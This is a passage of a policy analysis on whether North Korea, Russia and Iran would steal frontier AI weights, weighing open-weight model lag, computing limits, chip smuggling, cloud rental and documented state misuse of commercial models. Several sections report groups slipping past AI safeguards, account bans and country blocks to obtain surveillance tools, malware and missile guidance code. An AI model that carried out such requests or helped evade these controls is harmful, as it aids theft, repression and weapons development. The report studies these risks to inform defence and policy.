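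Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer estimate in May 2026, saying that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate covered the whole country, not only its published models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people think the gap is large.

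Open-weight models can already be used to do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to users. Because the model started from flaws that Mozilla had already found and repaired, the result is weak evidence of how well it would find unknown ones.

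### When a few months matter

A rough estimate shows what North Korea would give up by using a free model:

gain from theft = extra yearly income × years until free models catch up × chance of success − cost of the operation

Suppose that hackers who make $1 billion a year could raise their income by 20 percent with a free model or by 30 percent with a stolen frontier model. The stolen model would bring in an extra $100 million a year, or $50 million in total if free models caught up in six months. An operation at RAND's level for a typical state attacker costs up to $10 million. At the full $10 million, the theft would pay only if it had better than a one in five chance of success. That leaves out the cost of accelerators and the money that the operation's 100 skilled people could have stolen from exchanges in the same year. The income figures are invented, but the example helps explain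 why a planner might not find weight theft attractive.

People who expect sanctioned states to steal weights can reply that the value of hacking ability does not grow smoothly. A model that is slightly better on average may find a flaw that every other model misses, and one flaw in the right system could be worth billions. The FBI put the Binance theft at more than $6 billion, roughly six times what North Korea steals in a typical year. An average gain of 10 percent poorly describes a small chance of another theft that large.

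The strength of this reply depends partly on which models the defenders use. If exchanges check their own systems with the best closed models, they should find many of the flaws before a thief with a free model does, leaving fewer for the thief to find. Stealing the weights of those closed models would let the thief match the defenders but not overtake them. Exchanges that do no such checks would be much more exposed, and a free model might be enough to rob them.

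The reply also fits North Korea's record less well than it might fit Russia's. North Korean hackers usually get in by deceiving an employee. A fake recruiter needs fluent English and a believable story, and free models have been able to help with both for some time. The months by which free models trail frontier ones matter much more to a group that attacks software directly.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have narrowed the gap so much that restricting Mythos no longer achieves much. This overstates the case. If open models lag by six to seven months in hacking, and that lag holds for an unusually strong model, one as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive around October or November 2026. Half a year is long enough for vetted defenders to find and fix many flaws, though the fixes only help if users install them.

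### If the free models stopped coming

The view that sanctioned states do not need to steal weights also assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models. They might stop, because models are expensive to make and a company that catches up with the frontier may prefer to charge for access. Governments could also restrict publication. Mozilla reports that the United States considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American developer had returned to publishing weights.

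A halt to open-weight releases would affect sanctioned states slowly, because they would keep every model they had already downloaded. If no better open-weight model appeared after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would be about 15 months by December 2027, by Raschka's measure. That is a long time in AI, and stealing weights would look much more attractive than it does now. China matters most because its companies publish the best free models. An agreement that led them to stop would make frontier developers' weights a better target, so those developers would need stronger security at the same time.

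### Identity checks, country blocks and bans

Country blocks are easy to impose and stop casual users, but they depend on where a user appears to be. Most North Korean IT workers abroad live in China, and Genians found that Kimsuky's machines were running a commercial service that disguises a user's location. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China either, but Chinese developers have still had millions of exchanges with it.

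Identity checks raise the price of each account, because a user needs a real person's documents and perhaps a helper. But for a mass-market service, even an accurate check would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5,000 of a service's 500 million users work for sanctioned governments. A check that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged one honest user in 1,000 would flag 4,950 government users and about 500,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged account in a hundred would be a real case. Few companies would turn away that many customers, and examining each case by hand would be expensive.

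Checking users is much more worthwhile for a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, because the company can check every organisation and person with access. Recorded Future recommends separate systems, close monitoring and vetting of individuals for such releases, rather than relying on partners' contractual promises. These measures would cost far less than checking the general public and would protect the abilities that free models lack. They would also slow down the defenders the company released the model to help, and some smaller ones might not take part.

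Bans are most useful for inconveniencing users and learning about them. A well-organised group may need only hours to find another account, but the company can study what the banned user did, look for related accounts and warn the likely victims. Just Security argues that such defences will never be enough, because the people behind the accounts lose so little when a company catches them.

None of these controls affects a model that runs on the user's own machine, because no company receives the questions and there is no account to ban. Genians learned about Kimsuky's models only because it was already watching the group's attack servers. Companies' reports on misuse therefore cover only the share of North Korea's AI use that goes through their services, and that share could fall as free models improve. Even if account controls worked perfectly, North Korea would still have a model a few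 months behind the frontier, and the main limit on its use would be the number and quality of the machines available to run it.

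## The view that computing power is the real limit

Stolen and free models both need computers to run on, and sanctions restrict computers much more tightly than model files. People who see computing power as the real limit conclude that sanctioned states already have better models than they can use well, so stealing another would gain them little.

윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a South Korean journal article on North Korea's AI strategy, says the main obstacles are poor hardware, chronic power shortages and a closed national network that leaves researchers short of data. The article also describes a government trying hard. North Korea planned to raise its science spending by 9.5 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025, when the total budget was due to grow by less than 4 percent a year. It publishes only growth rates, and the science budget includes space research, so outsiders cannot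 tell how much goes to AI.

### Running one model

The first requirement is enough memory to hold the model:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in 2025, has one trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator on which many developers trained their models in 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s. They usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a buyer would need two servers, with 16 accelerators and 1,280 gigabytes between them.

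The spare 280 gigabytes can hold the working record that a model has to keep of each task's text. If each record takes 10 gigabytes, the two servers can handle 28 tasks at once. The real figure varies several-fold with the model's design and the length of the text, but 28 is roughly the right number for a small team of hackers.

The prices sanctioned buyers pay are a better guide to the cost than Nvidia's list price. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 servers with advanced accelerators to Russia in about five months for some $300 million. That is about $270,000 a server, or $540,000 for two. In July 2025 the Financial Times found dealers in China asking up to about $490,000 for a server with newer, smuggled Nvidia chips, roughly 50% more than the American price.

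North Korea could afford either price. If laundering took half of the $1 billion it steals in a typical year, the country would keep $500 million. Two servers would cost about 0.1 percent of that, or about 1 percent at ten times the Russian price.

### Thousands of agents, and training

The cost rises quickly for a government that wants thousands of AI agents working at once. At 28 tasks per pair of servers, 5,000 agents would need 179 pairs, or 2,864 accelerators. This estimate is probably too high, because a company serving many users at once can share its hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that, over one day, it had served its main models to all its customers on an average of about 227 servers, when its app was among the most popular in the world.

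Training takes still more computing power. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, and the run used nearly 31 million accelerator-hours, equivalent to about 80 days of using all the chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and leading developers have since built much larger ones.

The table uses a price of $270,000 a server and an assumed power draw of about 10 kilowatts a server at full load. The last column compares the hardware cost with $1.75 billion, the lower of the two earlier estimates of what North Korea might keep from the Binance theft.

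| Use | Accelerators | Cost of servers | Power | Share of $1.75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team running one model | 16 | $540,000 | 20 kilowatts | 0.03% |
| 5,000 agents at once | 2,864 | $97 million | 3.6 megawatts | 6% |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model | 16,000 | $540 million | 20 megawatts | 31% |
| A cluster like xAI's in 2024 | 100,000 | $3.4 billion | 125 megawatts | 193% |

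Cost alone therefore rules out only the last row, and only if North Korea had to buy the machines. Renting 100,000 H100s for three months at $3 an hour each, a typical commercial rate in 2025, would cost about $650 million. North Korea could afford that after Binance, but it would have to find someone willing to rent it the machines.

These figures leave out buildings, cooling, networking, staff and failed experiments, which add a lot to the cost of training and very little to the cost of running one model. But they assume a developer that spends heavily. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators for about $5.6 million at rental prices, counting only the final run. V3 was competitive with the best American models of 2024 on many tests, which shows that a capable team can train a good model, if not a frontier one, with far less hardware than Meta used.

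Electricity is a weaker limit than it first appears. South Korean estimates put North Korea's output at about 25 terawatt-hours a year. A 125-megawatt cluster running year-round would take more than 4 percent of that, a lot for a country that already has shortages. The 20 megawatts for the Llama run would take about 0.7 percent if drawn all year. Two servers draw about as much as ten electric kettles. A training run also needs steady power for months, and North Korea's grid is unreliable, although the government could give one site priority over others nearby.

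### What North Korea is known to have

The best evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from its own scientists, whose papers often name the equipment they used. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state-funded research body, reported in November 2025 that some of them had used a banned Nvidia graphics card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* calls it the "RTX 2700", which is almost certainly a misprint, because Nvidia has never sold a card with that name and INSS's later work identifies it as the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018.

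INSS returned to the subject in a brief on November 26, 2026, which 박 (2026) describes in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*. INSS found that North Korean researchers train their models on one to four Nvidia cards that are five to nine years old. A 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University used four Titan XPs, which went on sale in 2017, and a 2025 paper from a mathematics institute used one Tesla P100 from 2016. *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), from ISW, an American research institute that tracks military developments, adds that INSS also found North Korea using the Snapdragon 820, an old phone processor.

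A Titan XP has 12 gigabytes of memory, so by the formula above, four of them could hold a model of at most 48 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size in the example. Small models that fit are free to download and can be useful, but they are much less capable than the best open-weight ones.

INSS estimates that four Titan XP cards would need decades to train a chatbot from scratch, but most chatbots would take longer. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.46 million hours of H100 time to train. At the manufacturer's rated speeds, four Titan XPs do about a twentieth of the work of one H100, so they would need more than 3,000 years to train the same model.

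North Korea nevertheless showed a chatbot on television on November 17, 2026. Its name means roughly "fountain of wisdom", and Kim Il Sung University made it with a trading company. INSS thinks the developers probably adapted a foreign open-weight model. The program tells users to ask only about science and technology, and a filter lets through only questions it classes as factual. An adapted model would keep traces of what it had learned from the foreign internet, including South Korean pages, even after further training on North Korean text, so the filter would make sense as a way to keep that knowledge from users. INSS concedes that a model trained at home could have the same filter, so this evidence is suggestive at best and weaker than the argument from hardware.

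University papers are an incomplete guide to what computers the hackers have. 윤 points out that the papers are often only one or two pages long and that North Korea does its military research in secret. The Reconnaissance General Bureau, whose hackers bring in the money, could presumably get better machines than a mathematics institute. Genians did not report what processors Kimsuky used to run its models.

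On the other hand, North Korean scientists openly named the Nvidia RTX 2070 as their equipment, although it was released ten months after the Security Council banned sales of computers to North Korea. Researchers are evidently not too embarrassed about sanctions to list their equipment, so if the universities had modern accelerators, one would probably have appeared in a paper.

INSS instead concludes from this evidence that North Korea can build a chatbot without advanced chips, and that sanctions centred on keeping chips out need rethinking because export controls do not cover published models. This is right about chatbots that answer students' questions, but it does not follow that old cards are enough for hackers who want a model near the frontier. INSS's own 2025 study suggests that they are not. It warned that a few people with powerful computing, which North Korea did not seem to have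 yet, could attack on a scale comparable to "industrial-scale efforts".

Published work by North Korean researchers also shows them adapting to the shortage of computing power. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), they design small programs that can recognise faces, track objects and imitate speech with little computing power and little data.

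### Does North Korea have the engineers?

In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a programmer who defected after graduating from a leading North Korean technical university says of generative AI, "They have the talent and can develop it." North Korea has worked on AI since at least 1998, when it developed a program called Eunbyul, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). More recently, 38 North described a new AI research centre called 227, which is under the Reconnaissance General Bureau and near the universities that train the country's hackers. The centre might use skills that IT workers have picked up in foreign jobs.

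Foreign universities have helped too. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 45 universities and institutes that had published papers with North Korean institutions, even though the Security Council suspended most scientific cooperation with the country in 2016. Several of the most active were Chinese universities near the border. Co-authorship gives North Korean scientists contact with people who have worked on better machines, but it does not show that anyone passed on secrets, and the partners included an American university.

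Training a frontier model takes people who have run large clusters and know what goes wrong, and nobody can learn that on four gaming cards. Running a published model takes much less skill because it comes with free software and instructions. A stolen closed model falls in between. If the thief took only the weights, engineers might have to reconstruct the developer's private software, without its makers' help, before the model worked properly. The need for skilled engineers is therefore one more reason for North Korea to prefer a published model.

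### Russia and Iran

Russia has far more computing power than North Korea, and some of it predates the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2021 the internet company Yandex built the Chervonenkis supercomputer with 1,592 Nvidia accelerators of 80 gigabytes each. If it is still running, its memory could hold more than 100 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The 1,111 servers from India would hold nearly 8,900 accelerators at eight each, more than half the number that Meta used for Llama 3.1, but nobody has shown that all the servers went to one user.

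Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter model in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. That puts Russia far ahead of the other two states, though its models are well behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

Russia's AI industry is still short of chips. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest equipment to replace. When Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024, it kept a large data centre in Finland, now owned by the cloud company Nebius, so Russian developers lost access to a modern site abroad. According to 윤, Russia has responded by turning to China. President Vladimir Putin ordered more cooperation on AI with China at the start of 2025, and Sberbank announced joint research with Chinese scientists soon afterwards.

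Less is known about Iran. Its government opened a supercomputer called Simorgh in 2021 with a claimed speed of 0.56 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second). Chervonenkis reached about 21.5 petaflops in a standard test, nearly 40 times as fast. Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Dorna, for example, is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that a company called Part trained further on Persian text. It fits on a single ordinary graphics card.

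Iran has severe power shortages, which led officials to close schools and government offices in many provinces in late 2024. But the tracing company Elliptic estimated in 2021 that Iran did about 4.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining, which takes as much electricity as a very large data centre. The specialised computers used for mining cannot run language models. But Iran imported and powered large numbers of these machines under sanctions, so it could probably run a few hundred servers if it could buy them.

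### How restricted chips reach barred buyers

Most of what is known about chip smuggling concerns China, because the United States has put most of its effort there. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of this trade is visible.

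Court cases confirm part of it:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. A minister said the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people in a Florida case. They had allegedly got 400 older Nvidia accelerators to China through Southeast Asia, and the authorities stopped later shipments of newer ones.
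- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and their successors.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The servers had gone first to a company in Southeast Asia.

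The accused in these cases were mostly traders and people in the technology business. Intermediaries in third countries matter because they let sellers point to a lawful customer. The Indian shipments to Russia worked in much the same way, but Bloomberg found them in trade data rather than a court file, and India had not banned such exports.

No public case appears to show a frontier-grade accelerator reaching North Korea or Iran. American prosecutions over Iran's purchases have mostly concerned parts for drones and missiles. According to ISW, INSS found that North Korea gets export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. The cards INSS named are old consumer and research models, which sell second-hand worldwide.

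A small North Korean purchase would be very hard to notice. Sixteen accelerators are about one in 9,000 of the chips that smugglers took to China in 2024, by the median estimate. The 2,864 needed for thousands of agents are about 2 percent of that total, and the 16,000 needed for a training run like Llama's are 11 percent. To buy 16,000, North Korea would have to outbid large Chinese companies, and the shipments would involve many more people who might talk.

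### Renting computing power abroad

A state can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, because American controls long covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. One count, in the Korean trade report *中 기업에 빌려주면 엔비디아 칩 못 산다* (AI Post, 2026), put rented machines abroad at about 24 percent of China's AI computing power. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers training a model on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia.

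A new American rule against such access took effect on November 19, 2026. AI Post reports that suppliers then stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that distributors were selling off their stock. The rule is aimed at China, but it could also make access harder for North Korea if data centres in those countries start checking who their customers are. While distributors sell off their stock, though, a small buyer might find it easier to get a few servers.

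Nobody has published a case of North Korea, Iran or Russia renting a large number of accelerators under a false name. However, North Korean hackers have paid for ordinary servers with ransom money. Hyuk Kim, whose 2024 study for 38 North covers North Korea's AI research, urged cloud companies to vet customers more strictly because of the risk, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*.

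Renting 16 H100s at $3 an hour costs about $420,000 a year, a normal expense for a small technology company. At that rate, the Llama run would have cost about $90 million. Few providers can supply 16,000 accelerators at once, and those that can usually know their largest customers well. A false identity good enough to get a remote programming job probably would not hold up in negotiations with them.

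A thief who rents computing power also risks discovery, because weights stolen from a frontier developer would sit on someone else's computers, where the provider or the police might find them. Finding a free model there would not matter, since thousands of other customers also run it.

A state that uses a hosted model needs no AI chips of its own, so the argument about chips applies mainly to states that want a model nobody else can monitor or switch off.

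### Would Russia or China help?

Russia has promised to cooperate with North Korea on AI. Article 10 of their June 2024 treaty lists AI and information technology among the fields for joint research. According to 윤, the two countries held an information technology exhibition in Pyongyang that October, and the responsible ministries signed a cooperation agreement. Russia has also given North Korea air-defence equipment and drones in return for its help in the war in Ukraine.

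There is no public sign that this cooperation has included accelerators. Russia is short of them and buys its own through intermediaries, so it is unlikely to part with thousands, but a handful is more plausible. North Korea has sent Russia soldiers and large quantities of shells, and two servers would be a small gift in return. Russia would probably find it easier still to let North Korean engineers use machines in Russia, since nothing would have to be shipped. 윤 also suggests that Chinese or Indian technology could reach North Korea through Russia's network of friendly countries. The Indian servers show that the first part of that route, into Russia, works.

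China could supply much more computing power, since it designs its own accelerators and has many Nvidia ones. In 2025, 윤 described China as cautious about cooperating with North Korea. That was a fair description of 2024, when the two countries barely marked 75 years of diplomatic relations, but they have become closer since. ISW reports that Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, his first trip there since 2019, and agreed with Kim Jong Un to expand exchanges, including military ones. Trade between the two countries had already reached its highest monthly level since November 2017 in April.

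China was renting about a quarter of its AI computing power abroad, so it does not have much to give away. Openly sending accelerators to North Korea would also break a UN resolution that China voted for and give the United States another argument for tighter chip controls. The North Korean break-in at DJI, a Chinese drone maker, also gives China a reason not to supply the hackers with better tools.

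China is more likely to help North Korea through inaction. North Korean IT workers can use a server in a Chinese city without it ever crossing North Korea's border, so the ban on selling computers to North Korea does little to stop them. China has given no sign of acting on other governments' tips about these workers, and there is little reason to expect it to look harder for a few servers.

### Which uses the limit rules out

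For North Korea, a shortage of computing power rules out training a frontier model for the foreseeable future. The Binance money would cover a good part of the hardware, but the country would also need months of reliable power, engineers with experience that none of its scientists are known to have, and a supplier willing to risk a huge illegal sale. DeepSeek's example suggests that it could probably train a much smaller model, but it would have little reason to when better ones are free.

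Running thousands of agents is out of North Korea's reach today, though this conclusion is much less secure. The hardware would cost roughly $100 million at most, and the few hundred servers needed are a small part of what smugglers already move. The obstacle is access to the chips, not their price, and it could disappear if North Korea found one good intermediary or if Russia became more generous. Russia can probably run thousands of agents already. Iran may be able to if its suppliers can get the chips, but the public evidence is too thin to say.

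Limited computing power does not rule out a small team running one strong model. The 16 accelerators needed are easy to hide, and the cost is trivial compared with what North Korea steals. The hardware requirement is also falling. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier's earlier scores within about a year. Ordinary shops sell such cards, and North Korean scientists have been obtaining them, a few generations late, since the ban began.

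Computing power therefore limits how much sanctioned states can do with AI more than whether they can use it at all. How much this limit matters depends on the kind of work. A team that studies one exchange for weeks may need to run only a few dozen tasks at once, while a campaign that sends tailored messages to every employee in the industry, or searches large amounts of software for flaws, can do more with every extra server.

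## What sanctioned states would use the models for

Sanctioned states' current use of AI models is the best guide to how they would use stronger ones. The evidence is strongest for theft and hiring fraud, fairly good for espionage, surveillance and propaganda, and weak for weapons. It also matters how much a better model would help with each use, because a state gains little by stealing one for work that a free model already does well.

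### Robbing programmers

*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a North Korean group that uses AI heavily to steal cryptocurrency from individual programmers. Expel, the security company that published the research, calls the group HexagonalRodent. The hackers pose as recruiters and send applicants a coding test that contains malicious software. In three months they copied data from wallets holding up to $12 million. They probably could not take all of it, because some owners protect their coins with a separate physical device.

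Expel considers the group fairly unsophisticated. It looks for cryptocurrency and passwords on individual people's computers, and Expel has not seen it move from there into an employer's network, as TraderTraitor does. The hackers used ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. AI wrote two new tools they were testing and helped them make websites and staff portraits for fake companies, one of which they registered in Mexico.

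OpenAI described a smaller role for ChatGPT. It told Expel that a small number of accounts had asked about subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. It found no "novel capabilities". Both descriptions can be true, because Expel looked at all the group's tools and OpenAI could see only ChatGPT. The group's main malware is older, and Expel could not tell whether AI had helped to write it. Nobody knows how much of the $12 million the group would have reached without AI.

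Targets' own use of AI would limit how much a stronger model helps these hackers. Several targets asked a model to check the coding test, and frontier models often found the malicious code easily. The targets then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. The hackers now seem to be working on tests that AI will not catch, so a better model would partly offset improvements in the models programmers use to check them. Programmers who do not check the tests would be as exposed as before.

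### Fake applicants

According to 38 North, North Korea's IT workers use language models to tailor their applications to particular jobs and to help them answer questions in technical interviews. Since the third quarter of 2025, researchers have also seen more faked images and altered voices. The workers had already got past identity checks without faking faces or voices, so AI has made an existing fraud easier.

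The security company CrowdStrike identified 33 of these operations in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, an increase of 36 percent, according to Fortune. A single month in each year is a small sample, and CrowdStrike may have become better at spotting the operations. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, called the scheme "high tempo, low sophistication".

A stronger model would add little to North Korean workers' job applications, which are already good enough to fool recruiters, but it could help more once they are hired. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers could not write basic code or professional English without AI, yet were passing interviews and keeping their jobs. A model that can finish a day's programming on its own would let one worker hold more jobs and let people with less training take part. But a free model a few months behind the frontier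 would do this nearly as well. Better models may also shrink the market for remote programmers, since employers can use the models themselves.

### The Binance theft

Four days after the Binance theft, Bloomberg reported that security experts thought North Korean hackers might be using AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. They pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's report and noted that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, although its headline presents it as fact.

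A theft's complexity and precision are weak evidence that AI was used. TraderTraitor got into Bybit in a similar way in February 2025, when models were much less capable, so the Binance theft did not obviously require a new ability. The thieves moved the coins very quickly, but ordinary scripts can do that. Researchers suggested that AI may have helped in the thefts of April 2026, alongside face-to-face meetings with the targets that people had to carry out.

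Better evidence would have to come from the engineer's laptop, the hackers' own servers or an AI company's records, and nobody has published any of these. If the hackers used AI, it was probably for research and writing messages, which many models can do. A frontier model would matter much more if it had found an unknown flaw in Binance's software, but the company's preliminary account points to an employee's computer.

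### Looking for flaws in software

North Korean hackers use AI to study software flaws. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT45 had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests about known flaws and ways to attack them. APT45 is Google's name for Andariel, the group that stole weapons data from South Korean defence companies. Google judged that the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. It did not name a victim or the model used.

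Google also described the first attack on a previously unknown flaw that it believes hackers developed with AI. Criminals, rather than a state, were responsible and had planned to use the attack widely. Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

A stronger model would probably change the search for software flaws more than any other use in the public record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group had Claude search for flaws in security and network products around the clock, and one of its projects produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. North Korea's Andariel has more experienced people, and the Chinese-speaking group was not using Anthropic's best models. Since a single flaw in an exchange's software could be worth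 billions, even a slightly better model might pay off.

### Espionage

Morris's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* reports that the North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini to profile people who work in defence and cybersecurity, whom it has long targeted with fake job offers. The Iranian state-backed group APT42 used AI models to look up official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Record that North Korea and Iran had been early to use AI to deceive people. By September 2026, Google had also found Iranian hackers using language models to develop the systems behind their attacks and to create fake identities, ynet reported.

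The most detailed case is Russian. Anthropic found a group that used Claude at every stage of its spying, and Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence hackers who gained access to Microsoft's source code. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied email from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office, and took the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

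Claude saved the group a great deal of labour. When security products began to detect the group's malicious software, it had Claude rework the software, so recovering from each detection took the hackers less work than before. But Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. Midnight Blizzard had broken into Microsoft before models could do most of this work. A stronger model would probably let it spy on more organisations at once rather than break into ones it could not reach before.

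Better models could also help spies understand what they have stolen. The Russian group stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Such help might matter even more to North Korea, which has stolen many designs and has fewer specialists to interpret them.

### Surveillance at home

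Anthropic's report has more on Iran's surveillance of people than on its theft of secrets. The Iranian cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than its Fable and Mythos models.

| Who used Claude | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Two units tied to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies | Software to identify and track Iranians online | A browser add-on, now in use, that collects people's identities, and a list of 39 opposition accounts drawn from 155,216 tweets |
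| An Iranian hacker or group with 16 free accounts | Software to spy on people inside Iran | Programs built and tested on Claude, with no live attacks seen there |
| An account that did software work for the Iranian state | Parts of a mass-surveillance system, and information on American warships in the region | Software designs, and handbooks compiled from public sources |
| A group linked to Iran | Profiles of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | A system used to profile hundreds of people |

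Claude mostly did ordinary programming and analysis in these cases. Anthropic says that Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the hacker or group with free accounts, and refused less consistently when the purpose was harder to see.

A stronger model would change little here. Iran's security services already hold identity records and can arrest people. They lacked programmers, and models well below the frontier can now do much of that work. A case from Mali, a much poorer country, supports this. One consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not stop it.

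North Korea may also want AI for domestic surveillance. 38 North expects such surveillance to remain a priority there and says AI could add facial recognition and tracking to existing controls. Small, specialised programs do both jobs well, and North Korean scientists have already published work on such programs.

### Influence campaigns

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station created by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The station, Telegram channels and local news outlets all carried the material. The operator also had Claude write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Anthropic rated the Russian operation four on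 the Breakout Scale for influence campaigns, which runs from one, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to six.

Four other accounts supplied content to Russian state media, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and at least one item aired.

Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude mainly for planning. They produced manuals, false identities and lists of targets, and translated official messages into several languages. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, one of the institutions attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND. Anthropic rated the Iranian operations a three.

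Better writing would probably not help these campaigns much, because they lack audiences. Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response, and the operations with the widest reach used radio and television stations the state already controlled. Google reported in May that AI had not produced a breakthrough for influence campaigns, although one pro-Russian campaign had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists. According to 38 North, it is increasingly plausible that North Korea will try to sway foreign elections with AI. Nobody has tied the fakes that circulated during South Korea's presidential election to a foreign government.

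### Conventional weapons

Anthropic's six weapons cases were in China, Russia and Yemen. The case most relevant to a poor state involved a group in northern Yemen. The Iranian-backed Houthi movement largely controls that area, but Anthropic does not name an organisation. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude instead of software engineers to write guidance software.

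Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude why it had. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

One of the Russian cases involved freelancers rather than the state. They wanted to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. They got as far as running simulations and loading code onto circuit boards. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

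In the other Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European-made goods and to draft requests that hid the real customer. The goods included magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Briefings to the manager's director openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic does not say how many of the goods arrived. Someone in the same job could use an ordinary model to look for accelerators, since the work is mostly research and paperwork. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is particularly hard to catch because each request looks mundane.

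Stronger models would probably matter more for designing weapons than for buying parts. In Anthropic's tests, models have improved steadily on simulated weapons-development tasks. But the people in Anthropic's weapons-development cases already had the hardware and the skill to work with it, and a model could not have supplied either.

### North Korea's military and nuclear research

North Korea's stated ambitions for military AI go well beyond what it has shown. In March 2025 its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI, and in September 2025 that he had called AI a top priority for unmanned weapons. The photographs published with the reports show drones hitting targets, but not how much AI contributed or whether a person chose the targets. 38 North describes some of North Korea's work on autonomous systems and attack drones as being at an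 early stage. It also expects the country to experiment with AI in the command of its strategic forces.

Published research is a better guide to North Korea's ability. Hyuk Kim's 2024 study for 38 North found work on wargames, surveillance and nuclear reactor safety, but the reactor work is not weapons design. The old graphics cards that North Korean scientists list in their papers can train small object-recognition models, which would be useful in drones. Russia's experience of drone warfare in Ukraine would probably help North Korea's drones more than a frontier language model would.

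No public source appears to show North Korea using a language model in its nuclear weapons programme. The country carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, before such models existed. How many weapons it can make depends mainly on how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has. A stronger model might save its engineers time on writing code and reading foreign papers, but nothing published suggests that lack of such help is holding the programme back.

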